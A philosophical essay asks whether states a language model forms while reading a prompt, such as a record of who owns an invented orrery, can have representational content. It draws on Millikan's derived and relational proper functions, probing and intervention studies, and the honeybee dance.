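# Derived and relational proper functions for representations formed during in-context learning

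## Representations formed while a model reads a single text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Suppose one receives this prompt: "Maren Tolvick left her brass orrery in the village of Esk Harrow. Her brother Joss left a drum there. The owner of the orrery is". The woman, the village and the orrery are invented, so nothing in the model's training data mentions them. A good model will still put most of its probability on "Maren", and it could hardly do so unless something inside it carried information about who owns what. An in-context representation is an internal state of this sort, which forms while a model processes one text and is a candidate for representing something given in that text.

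It is hard to settle whether such states represent anything, and if so what. One of the main families of theories ties what a state represents to a history of selection, and the state about Maren formed too recently to have such a history. The philosopher Ruth Millikan met the same difficulty in biology and answered that a new item can inherit a function from the mechanism that produced it. Whether that answer applies to a language model depends on what the model does with the prompt.

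### From prompt to prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector (a long list of numbers) called an embedding. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that this first vector contains information only about its own token, so the vector for "orrery" does not yet contain any information about Maren.

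The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has one running vector, and each layer adds something to it. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. Two kinds of component do the adding: attention heads, which move information between positions, and small networks called multi-layer perceptrons, which work on each position separately. An attention head computes three vectors at each position, a query, a key and a value. At position i it compares the query with the keys of all positions j up to and including i, and takes a weighted average of their values:

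output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and the coefficients aᵢⱼ sum to one. At the final word "is", a head whose query matches the key at "orrery" can retrieve whatever earlier layers have stored there, which may include the fact that the orrery is Maren's. This is one possible route, and it would take experiments to find out which route a real model takes. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that this step is what makes attention heads powerful, because it lets later computation use information that is only implicit in the relations between vectors. An older recurrent network compresses the text it has read into a single vector and has no operation for comparing the vectors of two words.

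After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns these scores into probabilities. Software picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

Training changes only the weights: the embedding table, the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, the perceptrons and the output matrix. Developers feed the model a stretch of existing text, compare its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Everything else described above is an activation, a number that the model computes for this text and does not keep. The coefficients aᵢⱼ are also activations, although they are often called "attention weights". So the general fact that orreries are models of the solar system can remain in the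 weights for as long as the file exists. Maren's ownership of this orrery is not in the weights, so if the model records it at all, it does so in activations.

In-context learning is a model's ability to do something new because of what its prompt contains, without any change to its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use the term for whole tasks that a model picks up from instructions or examples, and note that nothing learned this way persists. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes a good example from Patel and Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 sixty numerical colour codes paired with colour names, then asked it to name codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, which made every pairing wrong by ordinary standards but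 preserved the relations between colours, the model scored 36%. When they shuffled the pairings at random, it scored 13%. The rotated pairings are unlikely to occur in any training text, so the model must have taken the scheme from the prompt. In the example of Maren's orrery, the model only has to record one fact.

### Probing and intervention

Researchers can't tell who owns the orrery by looking at a few thousand activation values, so they train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input and predicts some fact about the text. They collect activations from many prompts, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that this work peaked between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could predict properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length from a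 layer's activations.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used a task close to the Maren prompt. Each trial listed several pairings of an entity with a task, then some filler, and then asked for one entity's task. The experimenters drew new pairings for each trial, so an entity's name alone did not indicate its task. With six pairings, a guess among the listed tasks succeeds one time in six. Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, got 272 of 400 such trials wrong at the end of its training. On 225 of those 272, a probe still identified the right task from the model's activations.

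A model's scores can still contain the correct answer when the model answers wrongly, so an error alone does not show that the model lost the answer between its internal state and its output. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a toy case. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1, and let the model's scores for those two options be 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0, but that score reveals Z exactly. Ravulapalli and Chadha also fitted one decoder to Pythia's scores and another to its final internal state. On the fully trained model's errors, the internal-state decoder had no detectable advantage.

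A very powerful probe can also mislead, because it may work out something the model could never extract, so researchers prefer small linear probes. Probes may instead detect something that merely correlates with the fact in question. Yetman reports that Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that separated true statements from false ones inside LLaMA. The probes' accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, when the statements contained negations. A probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent, since a different probe might have succeeded.

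In a causal intervention, the experimenter changes an activation partway through the computation, lets the remaining layers run, and observes the output. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of the prompt "I ate these". If editing the state for "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" likelier than "apples", then the model was using that state to track number. On failed trials, Ravulapalli and Chadha added to the activations a vector pointing from the model's answer towards the answer the probe decoded. In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 174 of 271 failures, compared with 21 for a random vector of the same length. Aiming at the true answer instead of the probe's corrected 241. This is decent evidence that the direction affects the output, though, as they say, it does not show that the model uses the same direction without the intervention.

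The two methods can also disagree. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but swapping those activations no longer affected the answer. This information was inert, meaning that it could be decoded but played no causal part in the response under study. In the middle layers, swaps flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. The mismatch is not limited to vision models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the information that probes had found and measured which abilities the model lost. They found that a probe's performance need not match how much the information mattered to the task.

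### Why correlation does not give content

Suppose, then, that a probe finds Maren's ownership in the activations and an intervention shows that the model uses it. Does the state now represent that Maren owns the orrery? What the probe measures is correlation, and the usual yardstick for that is mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The mutual information between X and Y is H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. This quantity is symmetrical, so smoke carries exactly as much information about fire as fire does about smoke, but nobody thinks that fire represents smoke. Things also carry information about much that they do not represent. Yetman observes that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, though the map is not about ink.

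Adding causation does not solve this problem, because a simple causal theory leaves no room for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) starts from what it calls the crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox at dusk and takes it for a cat. On the crude theory she has made no mistake, because foxes are now among the causes of her "cat" state, so the state must mean "cat or small fox". Every apparent error widens the content in this way and so no longer counts as an error, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. A language model would face the same problem. If the state that normally goes with Maren's ownership sometimes arose when Joss owned the orrery in the text, the state would mean "Maren's or, on occasion, Joss's", and the model could never get the owner wrong.

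A theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation, where a state's content does not fit the facts. The philosopher Harding holds that a model's activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Yetman drops the last requirement. A map that shows only the highways correctly will still serve a driver who stays on them, so error need not explain failure. That seems right about explanation, but the map is still wrong about the side streets, and some standard has to make it wrong.

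Teleosemantics is the family of theories that takes this standard from function. Joe's pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if damage prevents it from doing so. On the usual view, it has this function because glands of its type spread and survived by secreting melatonin. Function in this sense depends on history, so a thing can have a function it fails to perform. On Millikan's version, a representation stands between a producer, the mechanism that makes it, and a consumer, the mechanism whose work depends on it. A beaver that slaps its tail on the water is a producer, and the beavers that dive in response are consumers. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger at the place and time of the splash. The mapping rule is therefore that a splash at a given place and time corresponds to danger at that place and time. A splash made when there is no danger still represents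 danger, but falsely.

### The argument from missing history

Most teleosemanticists accept learning as well as natural selection as a source of functions, and some writers extend this to the training of neural networks, among them Goldstein and Levinstein and *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). Even if they are right, the state about Maren seems to fall outside. Training shaped the weights. It never shaped this state, which did not exist until the prompt arrived. The worry can be put as a short argument:

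1. A state has content only if it has a function.
2. A state has a function only if there is a history of selection for states of that kind.
3. The state that formed when the model read about Maren's orrery has no such history.
4. So that state has no content.

If this argument works, it applies far beyond language models. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) records the objection that people think about iPads, which played no part in human evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Selection never favoured that desire in anyone's ancestors, yet it is plainly about an iPhone and a tree. An argument which implies that his desire has no content presumably contains a mistake.

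Someone who thinks that information or structure is enough for content will deny that a function is needed. Someone else may argue that the history isn't missing, because the state belongs to a broader kind, such as "record of an owner", which does have a history. This leaves open why the present instance is about Maren in particular. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more speculatively, that a prompt containing worked examples can itself set a standard of success.

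On the inheritance view, the second premise is false, because a state doesn't need a history of selection for its own kind. It can instead get its function from the history of the mechanism that produced it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes the teleosemantic requirement in this weaker form: the mechanism that produces the state must have the right history, and the state must have the right kind of downstream use. For Maren's orrery, the question is then what training selected the producing mechanism to do, and whether that includes recording the owner of an unheard-of object.

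### Two kinds of novelty

How much inheritance has to explain depends on what is new. When a beaver slaps the water at a spot where no beaver has slapped it before, the signal and the danger are new, but the rule that connects them is as old as the signalling system. Maren's orrery may be a similar case. If the model has an established way of linking owners to possessions, such that replacing one component of the state replaces Maren with Joss, then her case is a new value under an old mapping rule. Inheritance seems adequate here, because past success with other owners and objects can explain why the rule holds.

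In other cases the context seems to set the mapping rule itself. With Patel and Pavlick's rotated colours, only the prompt determined which of the codes in the text went with which name. The model may still have translated those codes into internal states whose meanings did not change, so evidence that context sets the rule mapping internal states to what they stand for has to come from inside the model.

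In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3. They gave the model yes/no questions with each possible answer filled in, and found a direction in its activations that separated factual answers from false ones. When they told the model that it was "opposite day", the false answers lay further along the "factual" direction than the true ones after a few exchanges. The direction might only have tracked which answer was expected, so they fitted a new one that still separated true answers from false ones under the opposite-day prompt. They then replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. Along the new direction, answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they were, while answers to questions such as whether the model has experiences changed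 sides.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that reading such a direction the same way throughout a conversation can mislead. The direction may still stand for "factual", in which case the model's states misrepresent the facts by the end of the conversation. Or it may have come to stand for something else, such as what fits the role the model is playing, in which case nothing is in error. Lampinen and colleagues lean towards explaining the shift as role-playing. They also found that pushing activations along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. This gives some support to the idea that the rule for what the direction stands for has changed, at least on theories like Millikan's, where a state's content depends on what its consumers do with it. The science questions are some evidence against this, because the conversation would have had to change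 the rule for some topics but not others.

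## The bee's dance and the chameleon's colour: functions for things with no history of their own

A chameleon may walk onto a leaf of a shade that no chameleon has ever sat on and, if all goes well, its skin takes on that shade. Selection can't have favoured this colour, because no chameleon has had it before, yet it seems obvious that the colour is there to hide the animal. Millikan explained what justifies that judgement in the second chapter of her 1984 book, *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*, and restated her explanation in several later papers. She begins with functions that depend on an item's own ancestors.

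### Functions from an item's own ancestors

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough version of her definition. An item A has an effect F as a proper function if it meets either of these conditions:

1. A is a copy (or a copy of a copy) of earlier items that actually did F, partly thanks to the features that A copies from them, and A exists because they did F.
2. A is the product of an earlier device that had F as a proper function in its circumstances, and that normally brings F about, in those circumstances, by means of producing something like A.

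An item that meets condition 1 has a direct proper function. A human heart has the direct proper function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners survive and have children with hearts. An item that meets condition 2 has a derived proper function. "Proper" comes from the Latin for "one's own" and does not imply approval.

Copying alone isn't enough for a direct function, because every stage of a repeating cycle helps produce later stages of the same kind. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan therefore requires a history of competition. The trait must have lasted because its effect gave it an advantage over actual rivals that lacked it.

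### A function to match something

The mechanism that rearranges skin pigments turned some ancestral chameleons green and others brown. On every successful occasion it made the skin match whatever the chameleon was sitting on, and that match, rather than either colour, explains why the mechanism spread. A relational proper function is a function to produce something that stands in a given relation to something else, and matching the background is Millikan's standard example. (The example may not be good biology, since chameleons may change colour partly or wholly to signal to each other, as Roloff notes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*.) The function is also direct, like the heart's, because it depends on what the mechanism's ancestors did.

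Millikan uses an adding machine to show how something can produce a relation. The machine may return 237 on one occasion and 257,000 on the next, but its output is always the sum of its inputs. She thinks we should describe functions in the most general terms that still explain how the item works, and calls this the descriptive generality requirement. Her other example is a population of fruit flies that evolved thick skins under heat stress. The function of the thick skin is insulation, not just protection from heat, because it keeps out cold on the same principle. Similarly, astronauts on the moon still use the balance organs of the inner ear for their original function, although gravity there is much weaker.

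Millikan allows one exception in a footnote. If the adding machine looks up its answers in a huge stored table of sums, no general principle explains how it gets each one right, so no relational description of how it adds is correct. Whether a mechanism has a relational function therefore depends on how it works inside, and two machines that have produced the same outputs could differ in whether they have one.

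Some notation helps keep the remaining terms apart. Let M be a mechanism, y something already given, x the thing that M makes, and R a relation. M's relational proper function is to make an x such that R(x, y). On a particular occasion, y is a specific thing b, called the adaptor, and M then has the adapted proper function of making an x such that R(x, b). An x that M makes in performing this function is an adapted device.

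For the chameleon, R is sameness of colour. When the animal sits on a brown log, the log's colour is the adaptor, turning the skin brown is the adapted proper function, and the skin's brown colour is the adapted device. (These terms do not refer to evolutionary adaptation.) The adapted function ends as soon as the chameleon climbs onto a leaf. It can be new, because R can hold between a new x and a new y.

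### What a dance inherits

The honeybee's dance involves more steps. A forager that has found food returns to the hive, walks in a fairly straight line across the vertical comb while shaking her body from side to side, circles back to the start and repeats the run. Other bees follow her movements, then fly out. The mechanism that produces the dance has several functions, and it performs each by means of the one before. Roloff lists them roughly as follows for nectar to the southeast.

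| Step | The producing mechanism's function, in general | The same function on this occasion | What the dance inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the dance | Produce a dance that stands in a fixed relation to the nectar's location | Produce this particular dance | Nothing |
| Sending recruits | Make other bees fly towards that nectar | Make them fly southeast | Making them fly southeast |
| Feeding the colony | Bring in nectar | Bring in nectar | Bringing in nectar |

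Roloff then defines the inheritance exactly. Let m be a producer and m* its product. The product m* has an effect F₂ as a derived proper function if and only if:

1. m has both F₁ and F₂ as proper functions;
2. m performs F₂ by first performing F₁;
3. the way in which m made m* roughly fits a Normal explanation of how m performs F₁, and the definition leaves open how rough the fit may be.

In the bee's case F₁ is making the dance and F₂ is sending recruits southeast.

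A product can only inherit functions that its producer has. A dancing bee presumably also wears down the wax under her feet, but if the dance mechanism was never selected for doing this, the wear is a by-product and not a function the dance inherits. Roloff points out that a new mechanism that hasn't yet been through any selection has no function of its own, so its products inherit none.

The inherited function must also lie beyond the making of the item, as Millikan's 1984 book puts it, so the producer must perform it by first making the item. Many functions of a single thing aren't related in this way. A waterfowl's feathers keep the bird warm and afloat, but they don't do one by doing the other. Suppose the muscles that a bee uses in dancing also had the function of warming the brood. The dance wouldn't inherit that function, because the muscles don't warm the brood by making a dance.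 Millikan's 1989 wording, "by means of producing an item like A", is clearer here than Roloff's "by first performing", since it implies that the product itself helps to perform the function.

A product can have products of its own, which inherit functions in turn. Millikan describes sea otter pups, which learn what to eat from their mothers. If a pup's mother eats sea urchins, the learning mechanism has the adapted function of producing a state that disposes the pup to eat sea urchins. That state has the derived function of getting the pup to collect and eat them. A pup whose mother eats abalones acquires a state with a different function. Millikan thinks human learning nests such steps to any depth, with one mechanism forming concepts, which then have relational functions in forming beliefs.

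### One dance with numbers

According to *Machine learning reveals the waggle drift's role in the honey bee dance*, bees measure direction from the sun's azimuth (its compass direction) in the field and from straight up, against gravity, in the hive. A waggle run 45° to the left of vertical therefore indicates food 45° to the left of the sun. The duration of the run indicates distance. The review *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* describes a roughly linear relationship from under 100 metres to over a kilometre, with a slope that varies between environments. For simplicity, suppose one second stands for one kilometre in this colony.

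Let S be the sun's azimuth in degrees clockwise from north, θ the angle of the run clockwise from vertical, t its duration in seconds, and k the number of metres per second of waggling. The rule is then:

direction = S + θ and distance = k × t

At midday, with the sun due south, S is 180°. A forager finds nectar 800 metres to the southeast, at 135°. Her dance mechanism must produce a run that lasts 0.8 seconds at θ = 135° − 180° = −45°, which is 45° to the left of vertical. Recruits that follow the rule fly at 180° − 45° = 135° for 800 metres, which takes them about 566 metres east and 566 metres south of the hive.

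Later in the afternoon, the sun is at 210°. The flowers haven't moved, but the run must now be at 135° − 210° = −75°, so a dance that was right at midday would be wrong. Dancers rotate their runs to allow for the sun's motion. The adaptor is therefore the location of the nectar relative to both the hive and the sun.

Real dances are less precise. Schürch, in the *Proceedings of the 2019 American Bee Research Conference*, reports on 859 dances by 85 marked bees that foraged at known locations. Individual bees varied so much in how waggle duration related to distance that a statistically clear difference from an earlier calibration had no biological relevance. *Honey bees communicate distance via non-linear waggle duration functions* also disputes that the relation is linear. It is more sensible to say that a dance represents nectar in a rough area, because almost every dance would be false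 if it represented an exact point.

### From function to content

An item can have a function without having content. The chameleon's brown skin has the derived function of hiding the animal, but it doesn't represent anything. Kingsbury explains in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* that an item has content only if a consumer uses it as a representation and it belongs to a system in which different items correspond to different states of affairs under one mapping rule. Recruit bees use the dance to find nectar, but predators don't use the chameleon's skin to find out about the log.

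Any number of mathematical rules pair dances with places, including one that pairs each dance with a place 90° further round the compass. Millikan identifies the right rule using what she calls a Normal explanation, which explains how something performed its function on the past occasions that led to its selection. The most proximate Normal explanation is the least detailed one that still shows, without gaps, how the function was performed. For a heart, it includes the heart's structure, the blood vessels attached to it and the electrical impulses that stimulate it, but not the usual source of those impulses, which a less proximate explanation would add. The conditions that the most proximate explanation must include are the Normal conditions for performing the function.

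One function of the recruits' mechanism for turning a dance into a flight is to get them to nectar. In the past it succeeded because there was nectar at the place that the rule S + θ, k × t assigned to the dance. The rule that is 90° off can't explain this success, since there was usually no nectar at the places it assigned. Applied to the midday dance, the right rule gives the content "there is nectar 800 metres to the southeast". Recruits have also always needed oxygen, but no dance represents oxygen. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, make the same point about the beaver's tail slap, which varies with the danger but not with anything about oxygen.

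This is the descriptive half of the dance's content. Millikan thinks the dance is also a directive. Its derived function is almost enough to determine the directive content, because that function is to make recruits fly southeast. The descriptive content also depends on Normal conditions, because it is the state of the world that normally lets the consumer succeed.

A belief can serve its purpose even when its Normal condition doesn't hold. Kingsbury imagines someone who wrongly believes that it will rain, takes an umbrella and stays dry when a water pipe bursts. The belief's content is still that it will rain, because this lucky success doesn't explain how beliefs about rain have usually helped people stay dry.

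Suppose the nectar is still at 135°, but the forager mistakenly dances 15° to the right of vertical. Under the rule, this dance corresponds to a spot at 195°, 800 metres from both the hive and the flowers. On Millikan's account, the dance falsely represents nectar as being at that spot.

The dance now seems to have two conflicting functions. Its producer, given where the nectar is, had the function of sending recruits southeast, and the dance inherits this. But Roloff adds that waggle dances as a kind have a direct relational function, which is to make bees fly in the direction that corresponds to the dance's structure, in this case 195°. Normally the two functions agree. When they conflict, the content has to follow the dance's shape, since the mapping rule takes the shape as its input. If the content followed the adaptor, every dance would be about the nectar's real location whatever its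 shape, and no dance could be wrong about where the nectar is. The adaptor still determines what the forager should have danced.

By luck there might be a second patch of flowers at 195°. The mistaken dance would then be true, though nothing about that patch caused it. Millikan accepts this, because the recruits do just as well either way. Karen Neander, another teleosemanticist, holds that sensory states have the function of carrying information, and she gives the producer a larger role in determining content. The two views can therefore assign different contents to the same state. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, describe a rat for which red things are edible and blue things are not. A synapse that responds to red things makes the rat eat. On Millikan's consumer-based view the synapse's activity represents something edible, and on Neander's view it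 represents something red. Peter Godfrey-Smith objects that Millikan's view can give a state a content far removed from anything its producer can detect. Millikan replies that this is common and harmless, since beliefs about the future are also about things that can't have caused them.

According to Ryder and colleagues, Nicholas Shea argues that bees could manage with an arbitrary code, in which similar dances didn't stand for similar places. Such a code could serve recruits well for every dance it covered. But Shea thinks a system can represent something for the first time only if the relations among its signals are natural ones, such as one angle being slightly larger than another. Millikan answers that even codes built by substituting one sign for another can extend to new cases. On both views, a codebook with unrelated entries can't represent a direction it doesn't list, a limit it shares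 with the adding machine that uses a stored table.

### How badly production can go wrong

Roloff's definition requires only that production approximate a Normal explanation, because a stricter requirement would make mistakes impossible. Belief-forming mechanisms have the function of producing beliefs that fit the facts. Roloff argues that a belief produced in a completely Normal way would therefore be true. If only such beliefs inherited functions, a false belief would have no function, and so no content that could be false. Likewise, the forager's mistaken dance would be meaningless.

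It is hard to say how close an approximation has to be. Roloff discusses a case from Garson and Papineau. In ordinary conditioning, a rewarding outcome triggers the release of dopamine, which strengthens the synapses behind the behaviour. Amphetamines, alcohol and nicotine release dopamine without a rewarding outcome, and so strengthen whatever synapses led to taking the drug. Garson and Papineau deny that these synapses have functions derived from the normal conditioning system. Roloff replies that they do, because dopamine strengthened them in the usual way and only the cause of its release was unusual.

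That may be right, but the definition doesn't settle it. Someone who thinks reward is essential to conditioning could say the drug case isn't close enough. Or suppose a poisoned bee has a spasm on the comb that happens to look like a 0.8-second waggle run, and other bees fly off accordingly. It is unclear whether the spasm was a false dance or no dance at all.

Millikan accepts vagueness of this kind. She advises describing the clear cases, exploring how others differ from them by degrees, and then stopping. This works well enough for the poisoned bee, but less well for an activation that a language model computes on a very strange prompt, because nobody knows in advance whether that is a clear case. Roloff's treatment of the drug case suggests that a mechanism running as usual on bad input produces an error, while a breakdown in the mechanism itself may produce nothing that has content.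 This can only be a rule of thumb, because Millikan also wants malformed items to keep their functions.

### Are derived functions an extra theory?

Several critics think derived functions are an addition to the theory of selected functions. Beth Preston wrote in 1998 that selection in the derived case need not have any of the characteristic features of selection in the direct case. Justin Garson grants that derived functions work, but objects that Millikan first denies functions to things that aren't copies and then gives them functions of a lesser kind. He and Papineau prefer a broader theory, on which an effect can be a function if it explains why an item persisted longer than its rivals, whether or not the item was copied. On this theory, a synapse that survives because it led a rat to food has a function of its own. Garson and Papineau consider it an advantage that their theory accounts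 for new contents by selection alone.

Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, turns the complaint into an argument. If derived functions followed from direct ones, it would be contradictory to say that a chameleon's brain structures have the function of camouflaging it, that they have normally done so by producing patterns that match the background, and that the present pattern has no function. The combination sounds wrong, but Capraru finds no contradiction in it. If so, derived functions need a clause of their own, and "proper function" names two different things. Since matches between skin and background have recurred, one could assign the function to the whole match instead. Capraru objects that this won't work for a pen, which matches nothing in particular when it leaves the factory and may not reach its user until decades later.

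Millikan replies that her terminology "adds nothing to the original definition", because every mention of an adapted or derived function refers indirectly to a relational one. Roloff develops this reply by treating an adapted function as a relational function with the adaptor filled in, and a derived function as the remainder of the producer's task. All of these functions rest on a history of selection, and Roloff thinks they need no further unity. Pens and hammers have non-relational functions. Roloff adds that Garson and Papineau would need the same distinctions, since some things persist because they produce a relation.

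The reply succeeds for adapted functions. If a mechanism has the function of matching the background and the background is brown, then the mechanism has the function, for now, of making the skin brown. But Capraru has a point about derived functions. Here the product gets its function from the mechanism, and no statement about the mechanism's history logically entails that the product has a function. Millikan's own 1989 definition joins two conditions with "or".

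She has a better answer for the bee. All dances of one species guide recruits by their shape, and selection favoured them for it. Each dance therefore has a relational function through its own ancestors, and we only have to fill in its shape. Nothing needs to pass from producer to product. This works only where earlier products did the same general thing. If a product is unlike anything its producer has made before, even under a general description, any function it has must come from the extra clause alone.

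That seems acceptable. Millikan offers her definition as a theoretical one, like the definition of water as H₂O, and wants readers to judge it by its usefulness. We could also drop the phrase "derived function" and say that this dance is a mistake because selection favoured the dance mechanism for sending recruits to nectar by means of dances that correspond to its location, and this one doesn't. It is harder to say whether selection favoured a mechanism for producing a relation in general, or only for producing a stock of particular results.

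### A schema for other cases

To give a new item content in this way, we have to fill in six entries. The last column of the table states each entry as a question about the prompt in which Maren owns an orrery.

| Entry | Chameleon | Honeybee | A model reading about Maren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | Mechanism that rearranges pigments | Mechanism that makes dances | Which components form the state? |
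| Required relation | Same colour as the background | Angle and duration correspond to the nectar's location | Did training favour them for making states that correspond to owners? |
| Adaptor | This brown log | Nectar 800 metres to the southeast | Is it Maren's ownership, as given in the prompt? |
| Range of admissible adaptors | Backgrounds it can match in the usual way | Directions and distances that the code covers | Any owner in any text, or only some kinds? |
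| Consumer | None that uses the colour as a representation | Mechanism that turns a dance into a flight | Which later components use the state? |
| Further effect | Predators overlook the animal | Recruits reach nectar | Does the state make "Maren" more probable? |

The range of admissible adaptors is the easiest entry to get wrong. It can extend well past the cases that occurred during selection, as the fruit flies' skins show, if the same explanation of how the mechanism works applies. How far it extends for human concepts is disputed. For a model, good answers about unfamiliar owners would be some evidence of a wide range, but an experimenter would still have to find out how the model produces them. If the model's components only stored separate facts about the owners in its training data, Maren would lie outside the range, and a state formed when the model read about her would inherit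 no function from those components.

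## Human concepts of democracy and microwave ovens: the dispute over new contents

A chameleon on an unfamiliar leaf still has to match a colour, and a bee that finds a new patch of flowers still has to send other bees to nectar. Colours and nectar mattered to their ancestors too. But people also think about microwave ovens, celebrities and democracy, which played no part in human evolution. Several philosophers doubt that inherited functions can account for such thoughts. If they can, the range of admissible adaptors is very wide, at least for human beings.

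### The objection

Justin Garson states the objection in a 2019 book, *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter*, in a passage that Roloff quotes. On Garson's reading of teleosemantics, an animal can represent something only if it has a mechanism whose evolved function is to make it respond to that thing in the right way. No mechanism evolved to make people respond in any particular way to microwave ovens. Taken strictly, this implies that nobody can think about microwave ovens, although many people do.

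Christopher Peacocke made a similar complaint in 1992. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most serious objection to teleological theories and shows that it extends beyond novel contents. People can think about things that lie in the future or don't exist, which can't have affected anyone's survival. Quarks did affect our ancestors, but they were everywhere, so they can't have given one ancestor an advantage over another, and selection can't single them out. The encyclopedia adds that no naturalistic theory has yet explained how we think about democracy or quarks. That is fair, but it doesn't answer Peacocke, who charges that teleosemantics can't explain this even in principle.

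Garson's first premise is ambiguous, and an example from Martínez (2010), in *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology*, helps to show why. A key-copying machine has the function of making a key of shape S if someone gives it a key of shape S. It doesn't follow that it has the function of making keys of shape S, since its designers may have had no particular shape in mind. Let F(p) mean that a mechanism has the proper function of bringing it about that p. There is then a difference between these two claims:

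1. F(for every x, if the mechanism meets x, it makes a concept of x)
2. F(the mechanism makes a concept of microwave ovens)

The first claim could be true of a mechanism that evolved long before anyone built an oven, but nothing in human evolution could make the second claim true. When a person with such a mechanism encounters an oven, we can say that the mechanism has the adapted function of making a concept of ovens. The objection works only if teleosemantics needs the second claim as it stands, and Millikan's version doesn't.

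### A mechanism that makes concepts

Roloff thinks the problem of new contents disappears at this point. People plausibly have mechanisms with the relational function of producing a concept of whatever they have just experienced. When someone first hears about democracy, democracy is the adaptor, and the mechanism's adapted function is to produce a concept of democracy. The new concept inherits the rest of the mechanism's task, collecting and storing information about democracies. Roloff explains concepts of communism and mastodons in the same way.

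This kind of explanation risks being circular. A theory of content is supposed to explain what makes a concept a concept *of* democracy, so it can't just say that the mechanism's function is to make concepts of things. Martínez raises a general form of this difficulty. To say that a mechanism's function is to make things of a certain type, we have to specify the type, and if we specify it as "things with the function of doing such-and-such", we have assumed what we wanted to explain.

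The second half of Roloff's description is better because it can describe the relation without mentioning content, if "information" is read as mere correlation. The mechanism is then supposed to set up something like a file, whose entries come to correlate with facts about democracies and then guide what the person does about them. But this is still a hypothesis about human psychology. Roloff says that mechanisms of this kind "could have" such a function, and refers to work by Millikan and by Dan Ryder on how they might operate.

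Classical conditioning is a simpler case, and both sides agree about it. When a dog repeatedly hears a bell before it gets food, the neurons that respond to the bell form connections with those that respond to food, because they fire together. Garson and Papineau say that the new connection represents that food follows the bell, although bells didn't precede food for the dog's ancestors. Because no reward selects this connection over a rival, they accept that its function is derived from the conditioning mechanism, which evolved to form associations that represent whatever regularities occur in an animal's surroundings. This is an open-ended relational function, so Roloff is understandably surprised that Garson elsewhere considers such functions very limited.

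Martínez agrees that unselected states get their content from selected producers, but denies that these states also get functions. Suppose a bee's dance points the wrong way. On a historical theory, a device malfunctions when it doesn't do what explains its existence. This dance is new, so no past success of its own explains why it exists. The mechanism should have made a different dance, but it seems wrong to say that this dance has failed by not being that other one. Millikan could reply, as she does elsewhere, that dances as a kind have a history. Martínez thinks the producer's function is enough to settle the content. If so, a second way to answer the argument from missing history is to deny that a state needs any function of its own to have content.

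### New beliefs and new concepts

Kingsbury defends Millikan but thinks derived functions are only part of the answer. She imagines being the first person to believe that there is play-dough stuck to her computer mouse. The belief inherits the function of taking part in inferences that help fulfil desires, but so does every other belief she has, including the belief that it is going to rain, so the inherited function can't explain why this belief is about play-dough.

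Kingsbury relies on the mapping rule for that. Replacing one concept in a belief with another corresponds systematically to replacing one thing or property in the state of affairs the belief is about. Past beliefs helped people because they fitted the world under this rule, and the rule covers many more beliefs than anyone has ever had. The play-dough belief gets its content from its place in the whole network.

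This works for new beliefs, but the believer in Kingsbury's example already has concepts of play-dough and computer mice, which leaves open where those concepts came from. Garson's rejoinder, which Roloff also quotes, concerns this gap. Garson says that the bee's dance can convey something new only because it has several parts, such as its angle and duration, that the bee can vary. On this view, derived functions cover all and only the contents that recombination can produce, which do not include "flatbed auto-feed scanners or communism".

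Roloff answers that Garson has chosen a very simple system and blamed the notion of a derived function for its limits. Every bee dance is about nectar, and only details such as place and distance vary, so no dance can be about communism. This is a limit of bee dances, and a mechanism with a more flexible relational function could have products with much more varied contents.

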